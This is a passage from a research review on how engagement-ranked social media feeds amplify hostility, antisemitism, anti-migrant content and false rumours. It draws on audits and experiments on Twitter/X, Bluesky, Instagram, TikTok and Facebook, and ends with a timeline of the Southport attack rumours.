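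No longer seeing a minority's ordinary posts could still affect attitudes. Agan and colleagues cite a long line of research on whether contact between groups reduces prejudice. They find the bias especially troubling because it reduces contact between people who have already made the effort to become friends. Researchers have used Twitter to test the separate question of whether more contact through a feed would make people less prejudiced.

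## Why hostile posts about other groups rise in ranked feeds

A post that insults another group can draw shares from people who agree with it and replies from people it angers, and a ranker that counts both will show it to more people. The person who wrote it sees the response and may write more posts like it. There is good evidence that ranked feeds contain more hostile posts than chronological ones, but most of it concerns hostility between Democrats and Republicans.

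Researchers found a link between hostility and engagement before they could isolate the effect of ranking. Observational studies, including one by Steve Rathje and colleagues in 2021, found that tweets hostile to an out-group tended to get more engagement. But as Milli and colleagues point out, these studies didn't account for whom users followed. Someone who follows angry accounts will react to angry posts even in an unranked feed. Users may also prefer the angriest posts from the accounts they follow, in which case ranking only shows them posts they would have chosen themselves.

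### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli and her co-authors designed an audit of Twitter to separate these explanations. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and recorded the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Because the latest tweets already reflected whom each person followed, any difference between the two sets came from the ranking.

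| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author's hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other party | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own party | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
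| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier and more hostile than those in the chronological feed, and people wanted its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Readers' party loyalties may have influenced their ratings, but the language model GPT-4 gave similar ratings for the tweets' hostility and emotions.

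The study recorded changes in readers' feelings about the parties moments after they read single tweets, and these changes may not last. Its participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* tests whether such changes add up over time.

The audit probably understates the long-run effect of ranking. If authors have learned that hostile tweets reach more people, they will write more of them, and these will appear in chronological feeds too. People also tend to follow accounts that the ranker has shown them. Both processes would make ranked and chronological feeds more alike, so comparing them at a single moment would miss part of ranking's effect. But the audit didn't track any authors over time, so it can't show whether they had learned this.

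### What people would choose instead

Milli and her co-authors then built a third feed from users' stated preferences. For each user, they scored roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the user wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's.

Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own party, such as Republicans' insults about Democrats in a Democrat's feed. Attacks on the other party remained about as common. The feed based on what readers said they wanted also contained fewer tweets from the other side, and it left readers feeling no better about the other party than Twitter's ranking did. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make a feed more pleasant while strengthening an echo chamber.

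A small change to the order of tied tweets avoided much of this problem. There were only three possible scores, so many tweets tied, and the original version ordered them at random. When the researchers instead placed hostile tweets below the others they tied with, hostility to out-groups fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. The test ranked only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's ranker. A platform could search millions of posts for polite ones from the other party, which users might be happy to see.

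### How angry replies train the ranker

A study of X suggests that replies are an important reason for the gap between what people want from their feeds and what they get. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users with the posts in their feeds. Participants filled in a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, humility and hedonism. A browser extension then collected posts from their "Following" feed, which shows accounts they chose to follow, and their "For You" feed, which the ranker fills. The researchers scored these posts on the same 19 values.

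Posts from followed accounts reflected users' values, but the ranker was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with those values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, so those reactions don't explain the pattern. But they often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the ranker appeared to learn more from them than from more common reactions (404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026)). During the study, in September and October 2024, the ranker probably gave replies far more weight than likes, as in the weights Twitter published in 2023.

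The mismatch was greater for Democrats. Epstein suggested this may be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are more willing to argue with posts they disagree with. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, a Democrat who replies to every post calling for mass deportations is training the ranker to show them more such posts.

The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that replies caused the mismatch. A post can also conflict with a reader's values without being hostile, as a boastful post about a sports car might for someone who values humility.

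X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely agreed with this explanation. He told users in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts written to provoke anger. He said that X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" in July, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code X published in August adds 15 points to the weight of such replies rather than multiplying it by 15. Epstein's data predate the change, so they can't confirm its effect.

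Several of the same researchers have built a tool that ranks posts by the values users say they want to see. In Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, the order it produced was almost unrelated to the order of engagement-ranked feeds, with an average match of 0.06 on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Epstein warned that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", much as Milli's stated-preference feed narrowed towards the reader's own side.

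### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outsiders can't change X's ranker, but they can build their own on Bluesky, a similar network that lets anyone create a feed. William Brady of Northwestern University had argued that people pay special attention to moral and emotional posts about their own group, and that rankers built to hold attention exploit this. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly gave each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Of these, 1,475 completed the study.

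One feed was reverse-chronological. The second, which was engagement-based, took popular posts from the past day and week and picked those most similar to posts the user had engaged with. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", also started from popular posts. It lowered a political post's score if a classifier rated it toxic or if its author had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and raised the score if the post made a reasoned argument. It ranked non-political posts by predicted engagement alone.

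A formula from the team's pilot shows how gentle such an adjustment can be. T is the probability that a post is toxic, C is the probability that it is constructive, and ln is the natural logarithm:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) ÷ (T + C)

The multiplier is 0.965 for a purely toxic post and 1.02 for a purely constructive one, so a toxic post with 1,000 likes scores the same as a constructive post with about 690. Re-ranking Bluesky's most-liked posts this way still cut the toxic share of the top 250 from 4.3% to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% among Bluesky posts in general. The drop amounts to only about four posts, so the eight-week experiment is much better evidence.

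In the experiment, the engagement-based feed contained more toxic, political and morally outraged posts than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the largest increases, in outrage and politics, were roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the 80% presumably refers to outrage. The redesigned feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one.

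In the paper's peer review file, a referee objected that measuring what each feed contained only checks whether the software worked. This is a fair criticism of the result for the redesigned feed, which was designed to penalise toxicity. Penalising posts that a classifier rates as toxic is a "top-down decision about content", although Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team made none. The criticism applies less to the result for the engagement-based feed, because its ranker favoured outrage even though nobody programmed it to.

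Strangers' posts were consistently more toxic than posts from accounts that participants followed. At the peak, 15.8% of strangers' posts were toxic, compared with 10% of posts from followed accounts. Feeds that show more strangers' posts may therefore show more hostility, even if they don't rank hostile posts higher among those from followed accounts.

Participants didn't have to engage with hostile posts to see more of them. Those with the engagement-based feed didn't post, like or share more toxic content than other participants, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with it. A small group of other Bluesky users made the toxic posts popular. So hostile posts can rise in at least two ways. On X, a user's own angry replies may attract more of them, while on Bluesky, engagement from other users was enough to push them up the feed.

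### What people thought others believed

The Bluesky experiment also measured perceived norms, which are people's beliefs about how others behave and what others find acceptable. To check these beliefs, the researchers compared participants' estimates of how common toxic posts were with a count of actual posts. They also compared what participants thought others would accept with what participants said they accepted themselves.

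People greatly overestimated the share of posts that were toxic. Before the election, the estimates of people with the chronological feed were about 33 percentage points too high. People with the engagement-based feed saw more toxic posts, but their estimates were 3.75 points lower and so slightly more accurate. After the election, the two groups' estimates did not detectably differ.

Participants with the engagement-based feed thought others were less tolerant of toxic posts, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, which made their estimates too low. This was also unexpected, since seeing more abuse might lead people to conclude that others tolerate it. Northwestern University's account quotes Brady describing the opposite error, but the paper's supplementary results match Kellogg Insight's report that people underestimated tolerance. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often start fights,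 and readers take the pushback as disapproval. The redesigned feed reversed part of the error before the election.

Participants with the engagement-based feed came to think that their party disliked the other side more, particularly after the election, but their own positions on six issues became no more or less extreme. On one of these issues, whether undocumented immigrants should have a path to citizenship, the difference before the election was about 1 point out of 100 and could easily have been chance.

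The experiment by Brady's team was too small to settle whether ranking changes how much people dislike the other party. A referee pointed out that Levy's Facebook experiment, with over 17,000 participants, had found effects on affective polarisation of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. Brady's team had planned to make dislike of the other party a main outcome but made it exploratory instead.

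### What hostile posts are worth to a platform

A platform has less reason to promote hostile posts if people enjoy their feeds more without them. After the election, participants with the redesigned feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed, and they logged in just as often. But the instructions required everyone to log in twice a day, so the login figures can't show whether people would have used the redesigned feed less if they had been free to choose.

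The Twitter audit suggests that companies face a trade-off between engagement and user satisfaction, at least in the short term. Twitter's ranking increased the time people spent on the platform even though it showed them political tweets they liked less. That time earns advertising revenue immediately, while dissatisfaction may drive users away only much later. Brady expects pursuing short-term engagement to bring diminishing returns, but results from eight weeks on a small, left-leaning network can't establish that for Facebook or X.

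### From parties to minorities

Hostile posts about Muslims, Roma or migrants may not rise in the same way, because these groups have fewer members to reply. If 1,000 people see an insult aimed at a party that 450 of them belong to, and 4% of those members reply, the post gets 18 replies. At the same rate, an insult aimed at a religious minority with 20 members in the audience would get fewer than one. To make up the difference, about 1.8% of the other 980 people would have to reply, whether to defend the minority or to join in the abuse.

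Epstein's results make it plausible that some hostile posts would rise through replies from people who object to them. People who value tolerance are likely to find anti-Muslim posts offensive, and if they reply to them as readily as Democrats on X replied to posts they disliked, the ranker will show them more such posts. Hostile posts could then become most visible to the people least likely to believe them. Where few people object, such posts would have to rise through likes and shares from people who agree, and would probably reach a more receptive audience.

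Platform rules also allow most insults between parties but prohibit at least some abuse of minorities. Brady's team filtered out hate speech before ranking, so its experiment can't show what an engagement-based ranker does with openly racist posts. A ranker can still promote whatever the filters miss or allow, such as accurate crime stories from an account that shares them only when the suspect is a migrant.

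The finding about norms may not carry over either. If people judge toxic posts unacceptable because they see others push back, they might reasonably conclude that slurs are normal when nobody challenges them, though Brady's experiment didn't test this. Brady notes that fear of attack already keeps many people from expressing their opinions online. Members of a small minority have particular reason for that fear, since each one who replies may face many more opponents than allies.

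People's preferences about parties may differ from their preferences about race and religion. Agan and colleagues' theory implies that ranking by stated preferences would show people more posts from racial and religious out-groups, because bias against these groups operates mainly in snap reactions. But Milli's stated-preference feed showed people fewer posts from political out-groups. Milli and her co-authors suggest that people may dislike the other party even on reflection, not just in snap reactions.

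Attitudes to some minorities may also be deliberate. Immigration is a central dispute between American parties, so some of the tweets in Milli's audit that attacked Democrats probably attacked immigrants as well, although the researchers didn't count these separately. If a reader sincerely wants to see posts calling migrants criminals, a feed based on stated preferences will keep them. Migrants who don't want to see these posts would encounter less abuse, but the people most hostile to migrants would see as much of it as before.

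## What audits find in feeds about minorities

Campaign groups, journalists and academics have tested what feeds show about Jews, Muslims or migrants by opening new accounts and scrolling. Some of these feeds filled with hostile posts within an hour. How much this proves depends on what the account did before the posts appeared and what the testers compared its feed with.

### How a test-account audit works

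Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 test accounts for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. None of the topics was a minority, but the audit followed the usual five steps.

1. Create the accounts. Each one represents an invented person. These were aged 18 to 24, connected through American servers, and mostly took one side on flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics.
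2. Give them a script. For a day, software searched for phrases on the assigned topic and watched matching videos. It then scrolled TikTok's main feed for up to 15 days, watching, liking and bookmarking videos that suited the character and skipping the rest.
3. Record the feed. The accounts came across more than 80,000 different videos.
4. Classify the posts. A language model, GPT-4.1, labelled each video from its description and a transcript of its sound. In a trial on 350 videos that people had already labelled, it got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90%.
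5. Compare with a control. Most of the accounts also watched cooking videos, which showed how strongly TikTok responds to a harmless interest.

TikTok personalised its feeds more strongly for cooking than for any of the other topics except US politics. Without the comparison with cooking, a feed that filled up with vaccine videos might have seemed to show that TikTok favours controversy.

### Antisemitic videos on Instagram

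The 2026 audits of antisemitism on Instagram used far fewer accounts, and two came from organisations that campaign on the subject. The Nexus Project calls itself a watchdog in Berman Archive's *Democracy and Antisemitism*. The Combat Antisemitism Movement has called on Meta to "take real responsibility", according to Jewish Insider. Their findings may well be right, but both groups had more reason to publish an alarming result than an unremarkable one.

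For the Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), a researcher opened an account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first was an AI-generated scene of Jews in a synagogue worshipping the Antichrist. Within an hour Instagram had recommended 15 videos, of which 14 were antisemitic and nine came from verified accounts, according to The Christian Century's *Instagram is rife with antisemitic content, report says*. Harrison Dupré reports that AI had generated "much" of the antisemitic material the Nexus Project found on Instagram. Without a figure for that share, it is impossible to tell whether AI-made posts rank higher or there are simply more of them.

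The Nexus Project puts much of the blame on changes Meta made in January 2025. Meta ended its fact-checking programme, lifted some restrictions on speech and focused enforcement on illegal and high-severity content. According to the Nexus Project, Meta also stopped almost all pre-emptive removal of bigotry on Instagram and stopped demoting posts that its systems had flagged only as possible violations. Ending those demotions would directly raise such posts in the feed. But a single test in late 2026 can't show what the same searches would have produced in 2024.

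The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, compared views before and after the changes. Views of 11 accounts selling Nazi-themed and racist merchandise rose nearly fourfold, according to BJF's *Study: Instagram Algorithm Drove Extremist, Antisemitic Merch to 1.5B Views*. This suggests that the changes increased views, but accounts popular enough to attract a campaign group's attention will usually have had fewer views in the past, whatever the rules were.

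Meta replied that it had removed no protections specific to antisemitism and still prohibited Holocaust denial and harmful stereotypes about Jews. It added that the prevalence of hateful conduct violations had been steady since 2025. Because Meta made the changes that same year, the figure doesn't rule out a rise caused by them. It also excludes hostile posts that Meta doesn't consider violations. When the Nexus Project reported videos, Instagram quickly replied that they did not break its rules.

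Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the news site Futurism, then repeated the test. On a new account she searched for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism". The first results ranged from a travel video about beautiful synagogues to memes and conspiracy theories. She liked and followed nothing, but tapped on some of the hateful posts and scrolled through the accounts behind them. Antisemitic posts reached her home feed within 20 minutes and dominated it within an hour. When she repeated her original searches, the results were almost all bigoted or conspiratorial.

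Her feed also began to include racial pseudoscience, Islamophobic conspiracy theories and posts disparaging Black people. A recommender that suggests what similar viewers watched would produce this pattern if people who watch antisemitic videos also tend to watch this other material. An audit that counts only antisemitic posts would miss this other material.

Meta objected that opening an account to engage with certain content did not represent "any genuine, legitimate use case". Few new users behave the way a reporter on assignment does, but a teenager who looks up "Judaism" for homework and lingers on a shocking video might leave a similar record of activity.

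### Accounts that tried to show no interest

The Combat Antisemitism Movement's research arm tried to avoid this objection. For *Algorithmic Escalation* (2026), Marks set up one account to simulate an interest in wellness and another to simulate an interest in fitness, both following only mainstream creators. The researchers scrolled through each feed for 45 minutes a day on three days in May, engaging only with ordinary self-improvement videos. When a conspiratorial video appeared, they recorded the link but did not like, share or save it.

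The researchers rated videos from level 0 (mainstream) to level 4 (explicit antisemitism), with coded antisemitism at level 3. The wellness account received 59 "classifiable" videos, of which 32.2% were at level 3 or 4. The fitness account received 71, of which 24% were at those levels. On the third day, each account received nine explicitly antisemitic videos, including translated speeches by Hitler.

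These percentages probably overstate how much of the feed was antisemitic. On the first day, 45 minutes of scrolling on the fitness account produced no recorded videos, so the count apparently leaves out most ordinary content. Users of the Chinese app that Luo's team studied view nearly four videos a minute. At that pace, the two accounts would have been shown about 1,000 videos, and the 36 rated as antisemitic would make up less than 4%. At a third of that pace, the share would be about 11%.

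Researchers also cannot be sure that they showed no interest. They have to watch a video long enough to recognise a coded reference to Jews, and many rankers count viewing time. In X's published weights, copying a link counts for far more than a like. If Instagram does anything similar, copying links in the app to record them would have trained the feed. A safer method is to film the screen, swipe at a fixed pace and classify the videos afterwards.

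In an early test inside Facebook, a company researcher opened an account on 4 February 2019 to see the site as someone in Kerala, in southern India, would. For three weeks the account followed every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or explore a page. Frenkel and Alba (2021) report in *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech* that hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence flooded the feed. The researcher wrote that they had seen "more images of dead people" in those three weeks than in their entire life.

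Because the account accepted every suggestion, the researcher's own tastes can't explain the result. But hardly anyone joins every group that Facebook suggests, and each new group adds posts to the feed and gives the recommender more data. The account's feed was probably worse than most real newcomers' feeds would have been.

### Missing controls and small numbers

The published descriptions of the Instagram tests mention no control account. Three kinds would have helped. An account that searched for nothing would show how often newcomers are recommended antisemitic videos. One that searched for "synagogue" but swiped past hostile videos would show how much the recommendations depend on watching them. A third could search for "sourdough" and watch baking videos. If 14 of its first 15 recommendations were about baking, Instagram would be treating antisemitic videos like any others. The main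 failure would then be recommending such videos at all, rather than giving them a special boost.

*Recommending Toxicity* tested for misogynistic content with five accounts on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts, each on a blank phone. On each platform, four accounts posed as teenage boys with various interests, and the fifth, a control, sought out nothing in particular. Auditors can also run the same test for several groups, as *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) did with Arabic videos attacking Muslims, Christians, Jews, atheists, Sunnis and Shias.

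The number of accounts matters more than the number of videos, because each video an account watches influences which one it is shown next. If a script fills one account's feed with hate, it might still work on as few as 5% of accounts, since at that rate a first try would succeed one time in 20. If it worked on 20 accounts out of 20, it would very probably work on at least 86% of accounts (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

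Tests that find nothing alarming attract less attention. ISD's *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* followed three accounts set up as men of about 30 who liked cryptocurrency, stand-up comedy or the video game Minecraft. Over two weeks, about half the recommendations matched the account's interest. The rest covered other hobbies, news and politics, celebrities, and health.

Even large audits go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their results hold only for a short time. For example, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that, in 323 experiments with test accounts, TikTok showed Democratic accounts more opposing-party content than it showed Republican accounts. In September 2025 and January 2026, Pecher's team instead saw feeds drift towards left-leaning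 videos, possibly because of national events.

### Migrants and other minorities

The 2024 election audit comes closest to combining a large, controlled design with a subject that concerns a minority. Its partisan differences were concentrated in topics including immigration and crime, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election*. But the researchers measured each video's stance toward the parties, and a video attacking Democrats over border policy does not necessarily demean migrants.

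*Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) looked directly for anti-migrant posts in the TikTok feeds of accounts trained to seem right-wing.

| Posts found | Germany | UK | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Borderline | 24 | 6 | 3 |

Borderline posts outnumbered explicitly hateful ones by three to one. They had links to hateful anti-immigration accounts but contained no explicit hate, so some may have been innocuous. The counts are also weak evidence of what other users see, because the accounts used in the audit had already shown right-wing interests.

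TikTok's rules ban hateful conspiracy theories about protected groups but only make posts that stereotype a religion or ethnicity ineligible for the main feed, according to VSquare (2026). Users can still find those posts by searching. In 2024 ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, found that TikTok suggested hostile search terms to people who typed "migrants".

How auditors define antisemitic content can greatly change their results. Marks counted the claim that 9/11 was an inside job as level 3, even though many versions never mention Jews. But a narrower definition would miss videos that use a juice-box emoji to mean Jews or play the Jewish folk song "Hava Nagila" over a conspiracy theory. Reporting each category separately, with examples, lets readers apply their own definition.

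For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 presidential election. AI agents with 14 personalities decided how to react to each post, which made the accounts less predictable than scripted ones. The ranked feed contained more toxic and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. But toxicity is an imperfect guide to hostility towards minorities, because an insult to a senator can score as toxic while a calm claim that Muslims are replacing Europeans may not.

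There is less evidence about other minorities. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025) studies accounts that attack trans people, but relies on earlier work for its claim that recommendations lead users towards right-wing content. *European digital transformation for Roma girls’ health* also cites other research for its claim that platforms amplify harmful content about Roma. Harrison Dupré's observations were not a controlled audit, but they are a reason to run one on content about Black people and Muslims.

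### News recommenders and migration

Researchers can avoid the problem of closed platforms by building their own recommenders. *Towards Analyzing the Bias of News Recommender Systems* (Alam, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022), which Areeb's review cites, tested four recommenders on 4,557 German articles about refugees and migration, from outlets ranging from the far left to the far right. Participants in an online study repeatedly chose one of six articles to read. Each recommender then suggested five articles to each person based on what they had read.

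Software labelled every article as for (+1) or against (−1) refugees coming to Germany. The researchers averaged these scores, so an average of −0.165 means that about 58% of the articles were labelled as against.

| Articles | Share against refugees coming |
|---|---|
| Whole collection | 52% |
| Chosen by users | 55% |
| RippleNet, which links people and places in the news | 54% |
| Transformer, which compares sentences | 57% |
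| TF-IDF, which compares distinctive words | 57% |
| Word2vec, which compares word meanings | 58% |

The three systems that compared texts suggested slightly more negative articles than people had chosen, though only Word2vec's difference was too large to be explained by chance. None of the four systems' suggestions differed reliably in negativity from the whole collection. The text-based systems also tended to suggest articles that matched each reader's existing leaning.

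The labels had no neutral option, and nobody had checked them by hand on these articles. An article against admitting refugees also isn't necessarily hate speech. When the researchers tested the text-based systems on articles that users had received at random, the systems predicted clicks about as accurately as chance, so they are poor stand-ins for commercial rankers. *NeMig* (Iana and Alam, 2023) is a later collection of German and American migration news, with user data, that others can use for such tests.

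### How many people see such feeds

The Instagram tests show that an ordinary search can lead in a few steps to a feed full of antisemitism, but not how many people this happens to. Another study by the Combat Antisemitism Movement found that 92 of 1,960 videos (4.7%) from Instagram "clip" accounts were antisemitic (Lempkowicz, 2026, *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral*). These videos were nearly seven times as likely as others to be among an account's most viewed. But high view counts can come from the ranking algorithm, sharing or an eager audience, and they don't measure how many different people watched.

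Data on real users can also leave the cause uncertain. *X under Musk's leadership* found signs that hate speech became more visible after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. It used likes as a stand-in for views. The ranker may have promoted hateful posts to people who liked them, or failed to demote enough of them as their number grew. Hateful users may also have become more active.

Meta's prevalence figures are averages, so they don't show how evenly exposure is spread across users. Suppose one view in 5,000 across Instagram is of a hateful post. If those views are spread evenly, hardly anyone sees much hate, but if they all go to one user in 1,000, hateful posts make up a fifth of what those users see. Meta could distinguish these cases by publishing how many accounts get more than a tenth of their views from such posts. Outside researchers would need recordings of the feeds of a large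 random sample of real users.

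## How false stories about minorities spread through ranked feeds

A false story that reaches millions of people usually does so in many small steps, as people who see it share it with others. Ranking affects how many people see each share, and a small change in that number can greatly change how far the story spreads.

### Sharing as a chain

Suppose 50 people see each share of a post falsely accusing a migrant of attacking a child, and 1.5% of them share it again. Each share then leads to 50 × 0.015 = 0.75 more on average. Those lead to 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and so on. The total, counting the original post, is:

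total shares = 1 ÷ (1 − further shares from each share)

If each share leads to an average of 0.75 more, the total is 4 shares. If ranking raises the audience for each share from 50 to 60 people, each share leads to 0.9 more, and the total is 10. A 20% larger audience per share therefore produces two and a half times as many shares and three times as many views.

| People who see each share | Further shares from each | Total shares | Total views |
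|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 4 | 200 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 10 | 600 |
| 65 | 0.975 | 40 | 2,600 |

With an audience of 67, each share leads to slightly more than one other share, and the story keeps spreading until too few people are left who haven't seen it.

Tempting stories and larger audiences both increase sharing. If 1.8% of viewers share a story instead of 1.5%, an audience of 50 produces 0.9 further shares and an audience of 60 produces 1.08. A story can therefore go viral because it is tempting and the ranker shows it to more people, when neither would have been enough alone.

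These totals are averages, and how far any one post spreads depends heavily on luck. With an audience of 50, about 47% of original posts get no shares, while a few set off long chains of shares. So one rumour's success doesn't prove that the ranker favoured it.

The chance that someone shares a story can also change as it spreads. *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* found that people using a simulated feed were more vulnerable to low-credibility posts when they could see how many likes and shares each post had. Readers may therefore be easier to convince of a rumour that has already spread.

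### Novelty, threat and outrage

The best-known study of how false news spreads is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They traced about 126,000 stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 that fact-checkers had judged true or false. People were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False stories were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise, fear and disgust. Twitter did not start ranking its feed until 2016, so for most of this period false stories had an advantage in an unranked feed.

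Later work narrowed these conclusions. False stories had also seemed to spread through longer chains of shares than true ones, but Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander showed in 2021 that this difference almost disappeared when they compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. False stories had a higher chance of being shared again at each step, and that was enough to explain the longer chains. Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that have already attracted attention, so the 2018 results may not apply to all news, although the 2018 researchers got similar results from a separate sample that fact-checkers had not chosen.

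An invented story about a minority can be both new and a perfect match for an old stereotype, which real events rarely are. If the story describes a threat, people have a reason to share it even if they doubt it. A mother who reads that Roma in a white van are taking children may fear the consequences of ignoring a true warning, while forwarding a false one harms Roma but does little harm to her.

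The most direct evidence concerns outrage. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets from the United States, comparing sources that professional raters considered untrustworthy with trustworthy ones. Links to untrustworthy sources drew more angry reactions on Facebook. On Twitter, the odds that a reply expressed outrage were between 1.4 and 2.7 times as high for untrustworthy sources. The difference remained when the researchers compared links posted by the same users, so it wasn't only because angrier people follow worse sources.

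In an experiment with 730 people, participants were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, whether true or false. In a second experiment, with 745 people, participants could generally tell true headlines from false ones, and outrage didn't detectably affect this ability. This suggests outrage works mainly by making people care less about accuracy when they share, rather than by fooling them. On Facebook, links that drew more anger also got more shares from people who hadn't opened them, but so did links that drew more of other emotions.

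The observational data contain ratings of sources, not individual stories, and an untrustworthy site can publish a true story. None of these studies isolates stories about minorities or the effect of ranking. Brady told Northwestern University that both algorithms and human psychology were to blame, and the team still hoped to isolate the algorithms' effect.

### Removing reshared posts

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested how reshared posts affect Facebook users in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*. They removed these posts from the feeds of randomly chosen American volunteers for three months around the 2020 election. Reshared posts made up about a quarter of what people saw on Facebook, according to R Street, a think tank.

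The volunteers saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less, and visited fewer partisan news stories. They also knew less about the news at the end, because friends pass on true stories as well as false ones. Their political beliefs and opinions did not detectably change. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking after the election to curb false claims of voter fraud, so even the comparison group did not have ordinary feeds for the whole study.

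A study published in July 2026 tested a larger reduction in misinformation. Meta and academic researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. Belief in false claims did not measurably change in this study either, even among the people who had seen the most misinformation beforehand, according to AdNews's *Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026). A misinformation researcher writing in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) called the findings the most rigorous answers yet, but warned that platforms might use them to exonerate themselves. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, surveyed two large groups of Americans over time and found no significant link between using any of four platforms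 and becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones.

These are good reasons to doubt that a few months of extra misinformation changes most people's political beliefs. They apply less to a rumour that brings a crowd onto the streets the next day. Readers may have no earlier opinion about who committed a particular crime, and a false belief about it can matter even if it lasts only a day or two.

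The experiments also changed too few feeds to stop a rumour. Removing reshares from one volunteer's feed takes one person out of an audience of 50, and the other 49 keep sharing. If Facebook removed reshares from everyone's feed, the chain in the example would end with the original post.

### How ranking may change what people post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on readers overlooks how ranking also affects what people post. Ranking gives some messages more attention, so people who post learn which kinds spread. Over time, this changes the supply of messages for everyone.

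A short experiment on readers can measure how ranking orders false stories, but not how many of them exist because of ranking, because the feeds being compared draw on the same supply of stories, as in the Twitter audit.

The Twitter audit and the Bluesky experiment support this argument's claim that ranking rewards hostility. Its claim that ranking rewards falsehood has only indirect support, from findings that untrustworthy sources provoke more outrage and that outrage attracts shares. McLoughlin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people learned from likes and shares to express more outrage, but people can do that without making anything up.

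Few studies have tested whether ranking has increased the total number of false stories about minorities. Hate speech on X ran about 50% higher in the months around Musk's takeover than before, but the researchers who measured the increase couldn't attribute it to any particular policy. Musk had brought back banned accounts and cut moderation staff. A better test would change the ranking for a whole language community and track what its members posted over the following year.

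Even if the supply of false stories has grown, beliefs may not have changed. If removing 70% of untrustworthy content has no measurable effect on readers, adding more may not have much effect either. A larger supply would matter most where a few people act on what they read, or where the stories harm the people they target whether or not most readers believe them.

### The false claims after the Southport attack

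On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old, Axel Rudakubana, killed three girls and injured ten other people at a dance event in Southport, in north-west England. He came from Cardiff and his parents were Christians, according to JURIST's *Rights organization finds X amplified anti-migrant violence in UK*. Within hours, posts called him a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat and gave him the invented name "Ali Al-Shakati".

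| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 29 July | The attack takes place late in the morning. The false claims circulate that afternoon. At 8:30 p.m. Lucy Connolly posts on X that people can set fire to hotels full of asylum seekers for all she cares. |
| 30 July | Police announce that the name is wrong. In the evening, rioters attack police and a mosque in Southport. |
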